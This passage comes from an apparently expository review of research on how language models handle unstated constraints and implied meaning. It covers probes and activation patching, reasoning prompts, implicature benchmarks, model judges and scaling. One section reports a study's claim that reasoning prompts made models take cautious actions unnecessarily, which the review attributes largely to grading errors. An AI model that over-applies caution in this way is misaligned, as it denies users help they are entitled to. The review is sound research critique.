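The simplest way to check whether a model has the relevant knowledge is to ask a follow-up question. With no other instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly recommended walking in all 20 tries. When Jo then asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", it corrected itself in 19 of them. Jo accepts that the question is leading, but it doesn't mention where the car has to be, so the model must have supplied that itself. In about a tenth of all the failures Jo recorded, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash and still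 recommended walking. One reply recommended walking but told the user to drive through the wash bay "when you arrive".

This is good evidence that one model had the fact it needed for one question. Researchers examine a model's activations to search more widely and without relying on what it writes.

### Probes and patching

A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on these lists. To look for a hidden constraint, the researcher runs the model on prompts where the constraint applies and on similar prompts where it doesn't, then finds weights that separate the two groups. The probe estimates

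p(constraint applies) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. The estimate is 50% when z is 0 and 88% when z is 2. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on prompts not used to train it.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups of prompts, but not what that information is. For instance, if the prompts with a constraint tend to be longer, a probe could succeed by detecting length. High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

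Activation patching tests whether information affects the answer. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on a donor prompt that states the constraint, such as one adding that the car must be at the car wash, and save the activations at one layer.
2. Run it on the original prompt, which leaves the constraint unstated, and replace the activations at that layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and see how far the probabilities of the two answers have moved.

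If copying the activations changes the model's answers, something in those activations affects the decision, though the test doesn't identify which part. If the answers don't change, the model may still use the same information at another layer or token.

Researchers often report the change in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. The measure here is

gap = log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

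An increase of 1 nat multiplies the odds of the right answer by e, or about 2.7, and an increase of 2 nats multiplies them by about 7.4. The walk-or-drive scores for different distances were also in nats.

### The August 2026 study

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, applied both methods to everyday questions. They took 100 scenarios from HOB, which all three had worked on. Each scenario had four versions: one with the hidden constraint, one without it, one that stated it outright, and one that replaced that statement with a neutral sentence. They tested 14 models and examined the activations of two, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

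The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt. For each model, the table gives the results at the layer where its probe was most accurate. The gaps are averages over the 100 scenarios.

| | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 27 | 20 |
| Probe accuracy | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Correlation between probe and gap | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Constraint unstated: gap before and after patching | 1.40 → 7.78 | 0.49 → 0.42 |
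| Constraint absent: gap before and after patching | 1.66 → 0.82 | 0.05 → 0.07 |

In Qwen3-14B, patching raised the gap by 6.4 nats when the constraint applied, equivalent to moving the odds from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the gap barely changed, falling by 0.07 nats. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that both models have the knowledge, since the probes found it, but don't reliably route it to the part of the computation that decides the answer.

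### What the probes may have read

The probes had to distinguish HOB's original scenarios from rewrites without the constraint, but the two versions differ in much more than the constraint. Li and colleagues, the larger team behind HOB and CORE-100, checked 100 of the pairs and found an average length difference of 10 words, compared with a quarter of a word in CORE-100. The August study appears to have used the same rewrites. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, got 87.2% of the constraint-absent prompts right in both studies.

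Li, Krishnan and Padman never tested a probe on any version of a scenario used to train it, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing that "gift card" means no constraint. But it could still learn a difference common to many scenarios, such as length or recurring phrasing. The probes also did about equally well on both kinds of prompt, but a probe that detected length could do that too.

The results by layer give some reason to suspect that the probes detect the words rather than a conclusion about what the task requires. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probe reached 87.5% accuracy at layer 4 of 24, within half a point of its best, and information available that early is more likely to concern the words. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose more gradually, from 80% at layer 3 to 94.5% at layer 27, which is more consistent with the model having worked something out. Testing the same probes on CORE-100's closely matched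 pairs would help show which they detect.

The evidence of poor routing is weaker still. Li, Krishnan and Padman had set 0.30 as the minimum correlation between the probe's output and the gap for good routing, and both models fell short at the chosen layer. (At another layer, GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.302, which the paper wrongly describes as below the minimum.) But a model that used the constraint perfectly would have a large gap in favor of the right answer whether or not the constraint applied, while the probe's output would be high in one case and low in the other. If the calculation pooled both kinds of prompt, such a model could show no correlation.

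### What the patches add

In Qwen3-14B, the later layers must have combined the patched activations with the rest of the prompt. The patch was applied at the last token in layer 27, where the activations may already contain the coming answer. But if it had simply copied "drive" from one run to the other, it should also have pushed the model toward driving when the constraint was absent. Without the constraint, the patch lowered the gap by only 0.84 nats, and the right answer stayed ahead.

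Even so, the donor prompt stated the constraint, so the patch shows that Qwen3-14B can use the constraint once it is supplied, but not that the model had inferred it from the original question. The averages also don't show how many wrong answers became right, and the model already favored the right answer on average before patching. Copying activations from an unrelated scenario would be a useful control, because it would test whether any donor has the same effect. Li, Krishnan and Padman say that their appendix includes such a control, along with tests of other layers and tokens, but it gives no results from them.

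The paper treats GPT-OSS-20B as a clear example of a routing failure, yet the model answered 94.1% of questions correctly when the prompt stated the constraint and 76.5% when it didn't. The information evidently reaches the decision by some route other than the single token and layer that were patched. The model also had almost no preference between the answers at that point, perhaps because it normally chooses one while writing its reasoning. If so, a patch applied before that reasoning would have little effect on the answer.

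Unused knowledge is still the more likely explanation for errors like the car wash error, mainly because models correct themselves so readily. The probing and patching results are consistent with this, but they cover only one layer in each of two models, which is not enough to establish unused knowledge as the general cause.

### Does reasoning make models over-cautious?

The August study also tested whether prompts could get models to apply constraints properly. It gave ten models each of the four kinds of prompt later used on CORE-100 (reasoning step by step, listing conditions, breaking down the goal and imagining a missing resource). Depending on the prompt, average accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points when the constraint applied, and fell from about 72% to between 24% and 29% when it was absent. Every model became more likely to take the cautious action unnecessarily with every prompt.

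Longer reasoning seemed to have the same effect. Four models answered with reasoning budgets from 256 to 16,384 tokens, and none got more than 22% of the constraint-absent questions right at any budget. Li, Krishnan and Padman argue that reasoning leads a model to mention the constraint whether or not it applies, and that the model then gives the cautious answer.

The results on CORE-100, which a simple program scored, were very different. The table compares the August results with those of Li and colleagues for the four models included in both. It shows how many percentage points each prompt lowered accuracy by when the constraint was absent, so a negative number is an improvement.

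| Model | Step by step: August | Step by step: CORE-100 | List conditions: August | List conditions: CORE-100 | Break down goal: August | Break down goal: CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.4 | 1.3 | 35.1 | −2.7 | 35.4 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.9 | 1.3 | 53.4 | 3.6 | 56.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 | 0.3 | 44.7 | 4.9 | 48.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | −0.5 | 54.4 | −1.3 | 59.6 | 0.2 |

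Nearly all the harm disappeared. Only the prompt about a missing resource still made DeepSeek R1 much more cautious and GPT-OSS-120B somewhat more so.

Grading is a more likely explanation than the differences in scenarios and answer formats. According to the August study's appendix, Qwen3-32B graded all 208,000 answers using HOB's instructions. Under those instructions, the judge sees the question, the goal, the right answer, the tempting answer and a description of the constraint. For HOB's own constraint-absent items, that description was "none". The appendix doesn't give the description used for such items in the August study. If it was still the original constraint, the judge could have marked correct answers wrong, as GPT-5.4 did when Li and colleagues gave it such a description in their CORE-100 check.

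The results for DeepSeek R1 strongly suggest that something of this kind went wrong. The model has no budget setting, so its four "budgets" were just repeats of the ordinary test. Yet its accuracy on constraint-absent questions fell from 76.4% in the ordinary test to between 17% and 20% in the repeats. More reasoning can't explain a drop of nearly 60 points, because the amount of reasoning was never changed. The same results also include an impossible accuracy of −2% for Claude Opus 4.6 at the largest budget.

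The evidence that mentioning the constraint caused the errors is also poor. The researchers counted a reply as mentioning the constraint if the reply and the constraint shared at least two content words, and almost any reply about washing a car will contain "car" and "wash".

The probe and patching figures don't depend on a judge, so they remain valid as measurements, though what they mean is still in doubt. The accuracies on questions where the constraint applied also remain valid, as does the finding that reasoning prompts raised them only slightly. The claims that reasoning prompts and longer reasoning make models far more cautious do not hold up. The study's division of models into those that over-apply constraints and those that miss them is also doubtful. It put GPT-OSS-120B in the second group because the model did 19 points better when the constraint was absent, but on CORE-100 the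 same model did 11 points worse.

### Prompts built from Grice's maxims

Reasoning prompts have had clearer success with implicature. In *Is the Pope Catholic?*, Kim, Taylor and Kang (2023) gave text-davinci-003 worked examples that follow Grice's account. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he is going to Paul's party, and he says he has to work late. The example then spells out the inference. Juan's reply doesn't literally answer the question, but assuming he is cooperating, some background knowledge must connect the two. Work usually takes precedence over a party at the same time, so he means no.

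| Test | No examples | Ordinary examples | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruis and colleagues' 600 items | 63% | 71% | 87% |
| BIG-bench's 492 items | 68% | 77% | 91% |

The model often filled in the missing fact correctly. In one exchange, someone asks whether a man can walk now and is told that he is as strong as an ox. The model wrote that such strength suggests he can move about, and answered yes. This fact wasn't in the prompt, so the model already had the knowledge and needed a cue to use it.

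The gain may be smaller than it looks. Ruis and colleagues got 79.7% from the same model on the same 600 items with five ordinary examples, which would make the improvement about 7 points instead of 16. Kim and colleagues also didn't test worked examples without Grice, so the benefit could have come from writing out reasoning of any kind.

Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, made a comparison closer to that one. They gave models 520 PragMega items with no examples and compared a prompt containing a short summary of Grice's theory with two ordinary prompts, one asking for the answer alone and one for step-by-step reasoning. Every model scored higher with the summary, by 3.2 to 9.6 points over the better of its two ordinary prompts. Phi-4, which had done better answering directly than reasoning step by step, gained the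 most. Naming a theory of pragmatics without explaining it helped most models a little.

A theory's name contains no information about the item, so this too suggests that models had some ability they weren't using. But Sato and colleagues chose kinds of items that test nonliteral meaning, so mentioning Grice may just steer a model away from literal options, as one of the prompts tested on PILAPS may have done. Including remarks that people mean literally would show whether the model had become better at telling literal from nonliteral remarks.

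### A structured prompt inside a longer one

Jo's car-wash prompt worked in a similar way. The replies suggest why writing out the situation, task, action and result helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 so much. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct replies, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Writing down the goal apparently helped only when the model included the car, although a model already inclined to answer "drive" might also be more likely to describe the task that way.

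The structure may also have made the remaining errors harder to correct. After the follow-up question, the model changed its answer in two of those three cases, compared with 39 of the 40 failures without the structure or any details about the user's car. Three cases are too few to establish a difference, but a model may well be more likely to keep recommending walking after writing a full argument for it.

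In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the same instructions worked every time alone but 0% and 30% of the time inside two longer prompts. Both were versions of one prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview-coaching product, with different user profiles. The study didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the question without the instructions, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

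Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which could make the model answer before it reasons. In a separate manual test, one reply began "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, reached the conclusion that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. A model writes in order, so later reasoning can't change an answer already written.

That is a plausible explanation for this reply, but it doesn't fit all the main results. With the first profile, none of the model's 20 replies mentioned the constraint, even after giving an answer. The long prompt also asked for most answers to be 30 to 60 words and told the model to speak as a job candidate, so the lack of room or the role may have interfered with its reasoning. With the second profile, seven replies mentioned the constraint, but only two of them recommended driving. In the other five, the model stated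 the relevant fact but didn't act on it.

### When step-by-step reasoning helps

Step-by-step reasoning is most useful when a model has the necessary fact but would otherwise answer from a familiar association, such as the one between short distances and walking. The reasoning has to come before the answer and include the fact that decides the question. A general instruction to think carefully may only produce a longer argument about the distance.

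The model must also be able to follow the reasoning through. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4 to human level on indirect answers but made GPT-3 worse, and in the August study all four prompts lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy when the constraint applied. Strong models have less to gain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right action every time a constraint applied in CORE-100, so no prompt could have improved that score. Reasoning modes added only about three points on BrainBench.

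Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model lacks and the user hasn't mentioned, such as whether a particular garage repairs tires. In that case, the model should ask or tell the user to check. Developers who add a reasoning prompt should test it inside the product's full prompt, on questions where the constraint applies and on matched questions where it doesn't.

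## Human disagreement, model judges and repeated trials

Reasoning prompts probably looked harmful in the August study because of how its judge graded the answers. Even with an accurate judge, conclusions about a model can depend on which answers researchers count as correct and how many times the model has to give them.

### When people disagree

Most tests of implicature have one official answer per item, but people don't always choose it. On the English humour items in PILAPS, for example, native speakers picked the official punchline only 66% of the time. Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, argue that studies that assume a single correct interpretation overlook normal variation in how people understand each other, and they call for scoring methods that account for it.

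The talk *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models. Pragmatics or Theory of Mind?* (2026) describes 708 handwritten items covering eight types of implicature, which the researchers also gave to people recruited online. In one item, someone asks what happened to the roast beef and hears, "The dog is looking very happy." Few people would miss the implication that the dog ate it. Another item, "John and Jerry bought a piano," leaves more room for disagreement, because it suggests that they bought one together but could also describe two separate purchases. An earlier talk, *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models* (2025), lists three ways of testing models: multiple choice, comparing probabilities and open-ended questions. Only open-ended questions let a model give an interpretation that the researchers had not thought of.

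Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, gives an example of how two-option questions can leave out a reasonable answer. In a warehouse, Alex says, "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board." The official reading is that she could have painted it but didn't, and the only other option is that she could and did. Kang points out that a reader might reasonably conclude only that she could paint it, but neither option leaves open whether she did.

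Kang's test has 36 items, six for each of six kinds of wording, and 20 native English speakers completed it properly. They agreed with the official answer 99.2% of the time on sarcasm but only 79.2% on roundabout descriptions of a cause, such as "The intruders were the reason behind the passing of the victims." The reported average of 92.1% seems to include three attention checks, which everyone in the final sample had passed. Without those checks, the average is about 91.4%.

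GPT-4o-mini got 31 of the 36 items right and Gemini 1.5 Flash got 29. Kang found no statistically reliable difference between these models and people, but the test had too few items to show that they are equally good. Both models did worst on items worded like the Carolyn one, so some of their errors may be reasonable readings that the scoring did not allow for.

Kang also compared the probabilities that two older models, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, gave to the interpretations. These models got only 16 and 20 items right. Kang concludes that this method fails to capture pragmatic understanding, but Kang used each method with different models, so the low scores could just as well be because these models are much weaker.

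### Two ways to score a split

Suppose a better version of the Carolyn item offers the readings "she didn't paint it" and "we can't tell", and 60% of people choose the first. One model, the majority model, always chooses "she didn't paint it". Another, the matching model, chooses it 60% of the time and "we can't tell" the other 40%.

The usual score counts only the majority's answer as correct. A score that compares distributions could instead measure how far the model's answers overlap with people's:

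overlap = 1 − ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂|)

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who choose each reading, and q₁ and q₂ are the model's shares. The majority model's overlap is 1 − ½ × (|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|), or 0.6. The matching model's overlap is 1 because its shares are the same as people's.

| | Majority model | Matching model |
|---|---|---|
| Score for giving the majority answer | 100% | 60% |
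| Overlap with people's answers | 60% | 100% |
| Chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen person | 60% | 52% |

The two scores rank the models in opposite orders. The average person would also score 60% on matching the majority answer, so the majority model would seem to beat people by 40 points just by always choosing the more popular reading.

These could even be the same model with different settings. If a model gives the two readings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, always choosing the more probable answer will produce the majority model's results, while sampling answers according to their probabilities will produce the matching model's.

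Which score is better depends on what the model is for. A chatbot that has to act on a remark should usually choose the most common reading, or ask when the readings are about equally common. A researcher who wants to predict how the public will understand an ambiguous notice needs the whole distribution. But a model that matches the distribution may still behave unlike any individual. If each person in the example would repeat their own answer every time, none of them would switch between readings as the model does.

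Some researchers already use graded comparisons. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compares five models' interpretations with people's using R², a statistic that equals 1 when one set of numbers predicts another perfectly. In the category of remarks that express feelings and evaluations, GPT-4 reached 0.97 and GPT-4o 0.82. But R² usually measures the fit to a line, so a model can score high even if it is consistently more confident than people.

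All of these scores also require enough people to estimate the split. If 60% of the population prefers one reading, the majority of a five-person panel will prefer the other 32% of the time. With 25 people, this falls to 15%. Ruis and colleagues had five people answer each item, which is enough for a good average over 600 items but not for a reliable split on any one item.

Researchers can instead keep only the items on which at least four people in five agree, as in DRInQ and CORE-100. This removes many disputed items, but a two-option item that splits people 60–40 would still pass with a panel of five 42% of the time. In about a fifth of those cases, the panel would agree on the less popular reading.

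### A replication that turned on four words

Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, set out to repeat Ruis and colleagues' test with newer models. They used the same dialogues and marked the models' written answers. Their results broadly confirmed the original findings. GPT-4 scored 86.1% without examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 89.0% with five examples, slightly above the human average of 86.2%.

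Cohere's Command R+ scored 79.8% without examples, which seemed odd because the older Cohere model that Ruis and colleagues tested had scored 60.2%. Korde and Resnik had also changed the prompts, so the improvement was not necessarily due to a better model. Three of the six original prompts began "Finish the following text:", and they had added "with yes or no" to get answers that their program could read.

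They ran Command R+ again with the original wording. It scored between 72.0% and 85.5% on the three prompts that they had never changed, and between 0.8% and 1.5% on the other three, where no more than 2.5% of its replies contained a usable answer. The six scores average about 40%. The paper gives an average of 50.8%, but that figure matches the share of usable replies, not the share of correct ones. The average score is low mainly because many replies didn't say yes or no, so it doesn't show that Command R+ understands indirect answers worse than chance.

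Requiring a fixed format did not fully solve the problem. Korde and Resnik had GPT-4o fill in a single true-or-false field. It scored 80.3% when they named the field "answer_is_yes" and 70.2% when they named it "implicature_value". The second name doesn't make clear what "true" would mean, so some of the lost points may reflect confusion about the field rather than about the dialogue.

The odd result came from the prompt, but it led Korde and Resnik to look more closely at the data and the task. The dialogues are invented ones from film scripts and practice material for an English exam, and linguistics students labelled them. In one, the question is "Have you found another school for the children?" and the reply is "We're still shopping around." The label is yes, although the reply suggests that they haven't found one. In another, someone asks, "Did he ever fall back on a run?" and hears,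 "All the time, sir." Korde and Resnik see no implicature here, since the reply answers the question directly. A model can get this item right just by knowing what "all the time" means.

Korde and Resnik also doubt that asking a model what an indirect reply means is the best test of whether it can handle one in conversation. People rarely ask each other what such replies mean, so a model has probably seen few of these questions in its training text. They suggest having the model continue the dialogue instead. If Juan says that he has to work and the model has Esther reply, "Great, see you at the party," the model has probably missed that Juan isn't coming. But somebody then has to judge the continuation.

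### Models as judges and as speakers

Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another model as the judge. This assumes that the judge can recognise a good answer. A model that can do this may still not give good answers itself.

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, used the same items to compare the two abilities in 14 models. They tested presuppositions and logical deduction, and warn that their results may not carry over to implicature.

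In one task, Sieker and Zarrieß asked models to label models' answers to German questions and prompts about politics that contained false assumptions. "How old is the current king of France?" also contains a false assumption, and a good speaker would point out that France has no king. In earlier studies, people had labelled such answers as accepting the false assumption, rejecting it or unclear. Sieker and Zarrieß counted a model's label as correct if it matched the human one. They could do this for only three models.

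| Model | False scenarios: as speaker | False scenarios: as judge | False claims: as speaker | False claims: as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2% | 33% | 10% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 44% | 21% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 78% | 38% | 63% |

Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that models are generally better judges than speakers. This comparison is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because a judge picking one of the three labels at random would be right 33% of the time. Mistral's 33% therefore doesn't show any ability to judge. GPT-4o's 63% on false claims is better evidence, since it is well above both chance and its own 38% as a speaker.

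A second task tested choices such as "the sun" or "a sun", where "a" wrongly suggests that there could be several. As speakers, models filled a gap with one of two words, and as judges, they decided whether a completed sentence was appropriate. Both roles had two options, so guessing would score 50% in either. Qwen3-14B was right 98% of the time as a judge and 42% as a speaker, while GPT-4o was right 92% and 67% of the time. Many models tended to fill the gap with "a", even where they correctly rejected a sentence with "a" as judges.

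The strongest models did not follow this pattern. GPT-4.1 scored 99% as a judge and 97% as a speaker. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but judged only 86% and 82% of the sentences correctly. On the deduction task, GPT-5 was perfect in both roles. Several other models scored very low there because they ignored the required answer format, much as Command R+ had.

Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether a model that judged an item correctly was more likely to handle it correctly as a speaker. On the false scenarios, GPT-4o had rejected the false assumption in 97% of the items it judged correctly and 3% of those it judged wrongly. If it was judging its own earlier answers, as the design suggests, a simpler explanation for this apparently strong link is that it called nearly every answer a rejection. Those judgments would be right whenever the answer was a rejection and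 wrong otherwise, which would produce almost the same figures.

GPT-5's results on the second task show how a judge can distort a score even when it knows the right answer. Suppose a judge is right 86% of the time, for good and bad answers alike. If a model's true score is t, the judge will report

reported score = 0.86t + 0.14 × (1 − t)

When grading errors are spread evenly across correct and incorrect answers, a model that deserves 95% gets 82.4% and one that deserves 85% gets 75.2%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to about 7. Errors that affect one kind of answer more than another distort scores more, as when GPT-5.4 marked nearly all the correct answers as wrong in one part of the CORE-100 grading check. Researchers who use a model as a judge should have people regrade a sample of every kind of item.

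A communication game can test how models use language without asking a judge for an opinion. Sieker and Zarrieß cite a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues that tested models as both speakers and listeners in such a game and scored speakers by whether a listener understood them. In Frank and Goodman's game with coloured shapes, for instance, a model's score as speaker would depend on whether the listener picked the shape the model was referring to.

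A game in which a speaker must make a listener understand is closer to ordinary conversation than choosing from a list of interpretations, because the model has to find words the listener will understand. But a failed round could be the fault of either the speaker or the listener. Two copies of one model might also understand each other through habits that people don't share. Pairing each speaker with several listeners, including people, would help tell these explanations apart.

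### Right once or right every time

A model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Researchers who run several tries can count the model as passing if it is right at least once, or only if it is right every time. If the chance of a right answer is p on each try, and the tries are independent, then for four tries:

chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

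chance of four right answers = p⁴

| Right on a single try | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 97% | Over 99.99% | 88.5% |

Counting a problem as solved if at least one answer is right is useful for finding out whether a model can solve it at all, especially if someone can check the answers and keep the right one. The stricter rule is more informative for a person who asks a chatbot for advice, because they normally get one answer and may not know whether it is right.

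The two measures also help explain a model's errors. Suppose a model averages 90% because it has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. It will pass 99.99% of questions under the lenient rule and 65.6% under the strict one. If it instead always answers the same nine in ten questions correctly and always fails the rest, it will score 90% under both. A large gap between the measures means the model can answer many questions that it does not answer reliably.

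*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to questions that people find easy. The exam, from Google, has 544 text and image prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants, so a model has to be consistent across small changes as well as repeated tries. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

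The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. On the strict measure, which required correct answers across repeats and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score. All five passed every family under the lenient measure. Among the weaker models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures reached 80.1 points.

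Much of the fall from about 97% to 85.8% is simple arithmetic. As the table shows, a model with a 97% chance of being right each time will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time, and the figure drops further as the number of answers grows. The strict score makes the remaining errors easier to see, but it doesn't mean that the models have an extra weakness that the single-try score missed.

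Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and if a failure would seem absurd to an ordinary person. This favored questions that models were likely to get wrong, so the strict scores probably understate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general.

The exam provides very little evidence about how well models understand implied meaning. Kelly and colleagues built it around logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with false premises. Only four of the 136 families test commonsense and physical reasoning, so a single family would move a score in that category by 25 points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, so a model that scores poorly may still understand implied meaning, such as why someone mentions that the window is open.

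The method would be easy to apply to implicature, and it would probably matter there, since fewer than half as many models got the car wash question right on all ten tries as on a single try. But requiring the same answer every time makes sense only for items on which nearly everyone agrees. The matching model from the Carolyn example would give the majority answer four times in a row only 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and would fail the strict rule because it varies as people do.

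The human baseline would have to follow the same rule. People in these studies normally answer each item once, and they also make careless mistakes. Someone with a 95% chance of answering each item correctly would get four in a row right about 81% of the time. A model with a strict score of 85% would therefore be more reliable than that person, but it would look worse if its score were compared with the person's single-try score of 95%.

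## Whether larger models and fine-tuning close the gap

Models have improved greatly on tests of implied meaning since 2022. People attribute this to the models being larger, newer, or better trained. These explanations are easy to confuse, so each needs to be tested with a separate comparison.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Larger models do better | Several sizes of one model, trained on the same text in the same way |
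| Newer models do better | Successive models on the same items, with the same prompt and scoring |
| A kind of training causes the gain | Copies of one model that differ only in that training |

Comparing commercial models usually shows only whether a newer generation does better, not why. For example, GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o on BrainBench, but it may be larger, trained on better text and fine-tuned differently, and OpenAI doesn't publish enough to separate these causes. Newer models may also have seen older test items in training. A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model or more fine-tuning needs to know the cause, though someone choosing between two chatbots doesn't.

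### Size and the 2022 prediction

In *Large language models are not zero-shot communicators*, the first version of their implicature paper, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) reported that most model families did not improve with size. They thought it unlikely that "further scaling alone" would bring significant improvements. In the revised version, they were more hopeful about size, at least for tuned models. OpenAI's four text-001 models, from smallest to largest, scored 56.5%, 64.5%, 69.0% and 72.3% without examples.

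In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test without examples on newer base models, including the open OLMo-2.

| Base model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2022 result) | 175 billion | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 69.5% |
| OLMo-2 | 7 billion | 71.7% |
| OLMo-2 | 13 billion | 70.5% |
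| OLMo-2 | 32 billion | 75.5% |

The Qwen3 models trained on the same text, so they give cleaner evidence about the effect of size. Their scores rose about two points with each doubling in size. The OLMo-2 results are harder to interpret because the 13-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 7-billion one, and the larger models also trained on more text.

The difference between generations is more striking. The smallest Qwen3 model has about 1/290 as many parameters as GPT-3 but scored six points higher. The most likely reason is better or more plentiful training text, although some of the newer models may have been trained on the dialogues. Developers now often add questions and answers to the text used for pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), so a recent base model is less purely a text predictor than GPT-3 was.

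Base models have improved without getting larger, so the 2022 prediction has held up in one respect. But nobody has tested it directly by training a much larger GPT-3 on the same kind of text. PaLM's high score on the BIG-bench version suggests that a large enough base model might have come close to human performance anyway.

### One model at three stages

After pretraining, developers usually apply instruction-tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, and then preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of responses, one better than the other. Anyone can download the version of OLMo-2 from each stage, so Yu and colleagues could compare a model with its earlier versions. They tested six models at all three stages, plus four Qwen3 base models.

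Their test, ALTPRAG, requires a model to explain why a speaker chose one reply over another. In one item, a colleague asks, "Are you going to the gym?" One reply is "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up." The other is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke between people who know each other. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and when someone might prefer it. GPT-4o wrote the replies and reference explanations, and three of the researchers checked them and kept 650 of the 1,298 pairs.

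GPT-4.1 graded each explanation from 1 to 10 against the reference. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged around 6, and preference-trained models generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different training stages and picked the better one.

| Model | Supervised version beat base | Preference-trained version beat supervised |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 73.1% | 80.2% |
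| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 61.3% | 90.4% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning and preference training both help. Preference training helped all six models, but supervised fine-tuning seems to have made the largest OLMo-2 model's explanations slightly worse.

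These comparisons are good evidence that the training raised the scores, but weaker evidence that the models understood the speakers better, because preference training also teaches a model to write fuller and more polished answers. In another item, a nervous skydiver's instructor says, "Don't worry, we've double-checked it. You're in safe hands." The supervised model and the preference-trained one both recognized this as reassurance, but the preference-trained model also contrasted it with a joking alternative, and its answer won. GPT-4.1's scores agreed fairly well with people's, but people may also prefer a fuller explanation. Running the yes-or-no test at every training stage would help show whether understanding improved, but Yu and colleagues report it only for base models.

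Size also helped on ALTPRAG, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama model won 66% of its comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter one. Yu and colleagues also credit the amount of training text, because Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.48, while OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 4 trillion, scored 6.13. On the yes-or-no test, however, the OLMo-2 model scored more than four points higher. The two families differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show what the extra text contributed.

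### Learning from labels or from reasoning

In 2024, Shengguang Wu and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models* that preference training improves pragmatic ability more than supervised fine-tuning does. Yu and colleagues report that Wu's team called preference training a "near-free lunch" because it did not seem to harm general performance.

The usual method is direct preference optimization. For each response y, it measures how far training has moved the response's probability from where it started:

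ψ(y) = log p_new(y) − log p_start(y)

loss = −log σ(β × [ψ(preferred) − ψ(rejected)])

Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Training lowers the loss, which depends only on the difference between the two responses' ψ values. Suppose β is 0.1, and ψ is −1 for the preferred response and −5 for the rejected one. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.51, but the model is less likely to give the preferred response than it was before training. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

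*Understand the Implication* (Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on three small models, using yes-or-no questions with indirect replies. For example, the reply to "Can you make a cake?" is "Can birds fly?" Some copies of each model were trained only on the label, which here is "yes". Others were also trained on a written explanation, such as that the reply is a question with an obvious answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the correct explanations, but its attempts at wrong ones kept supporting the right answer, so a linguist wrote 50 templates for those.

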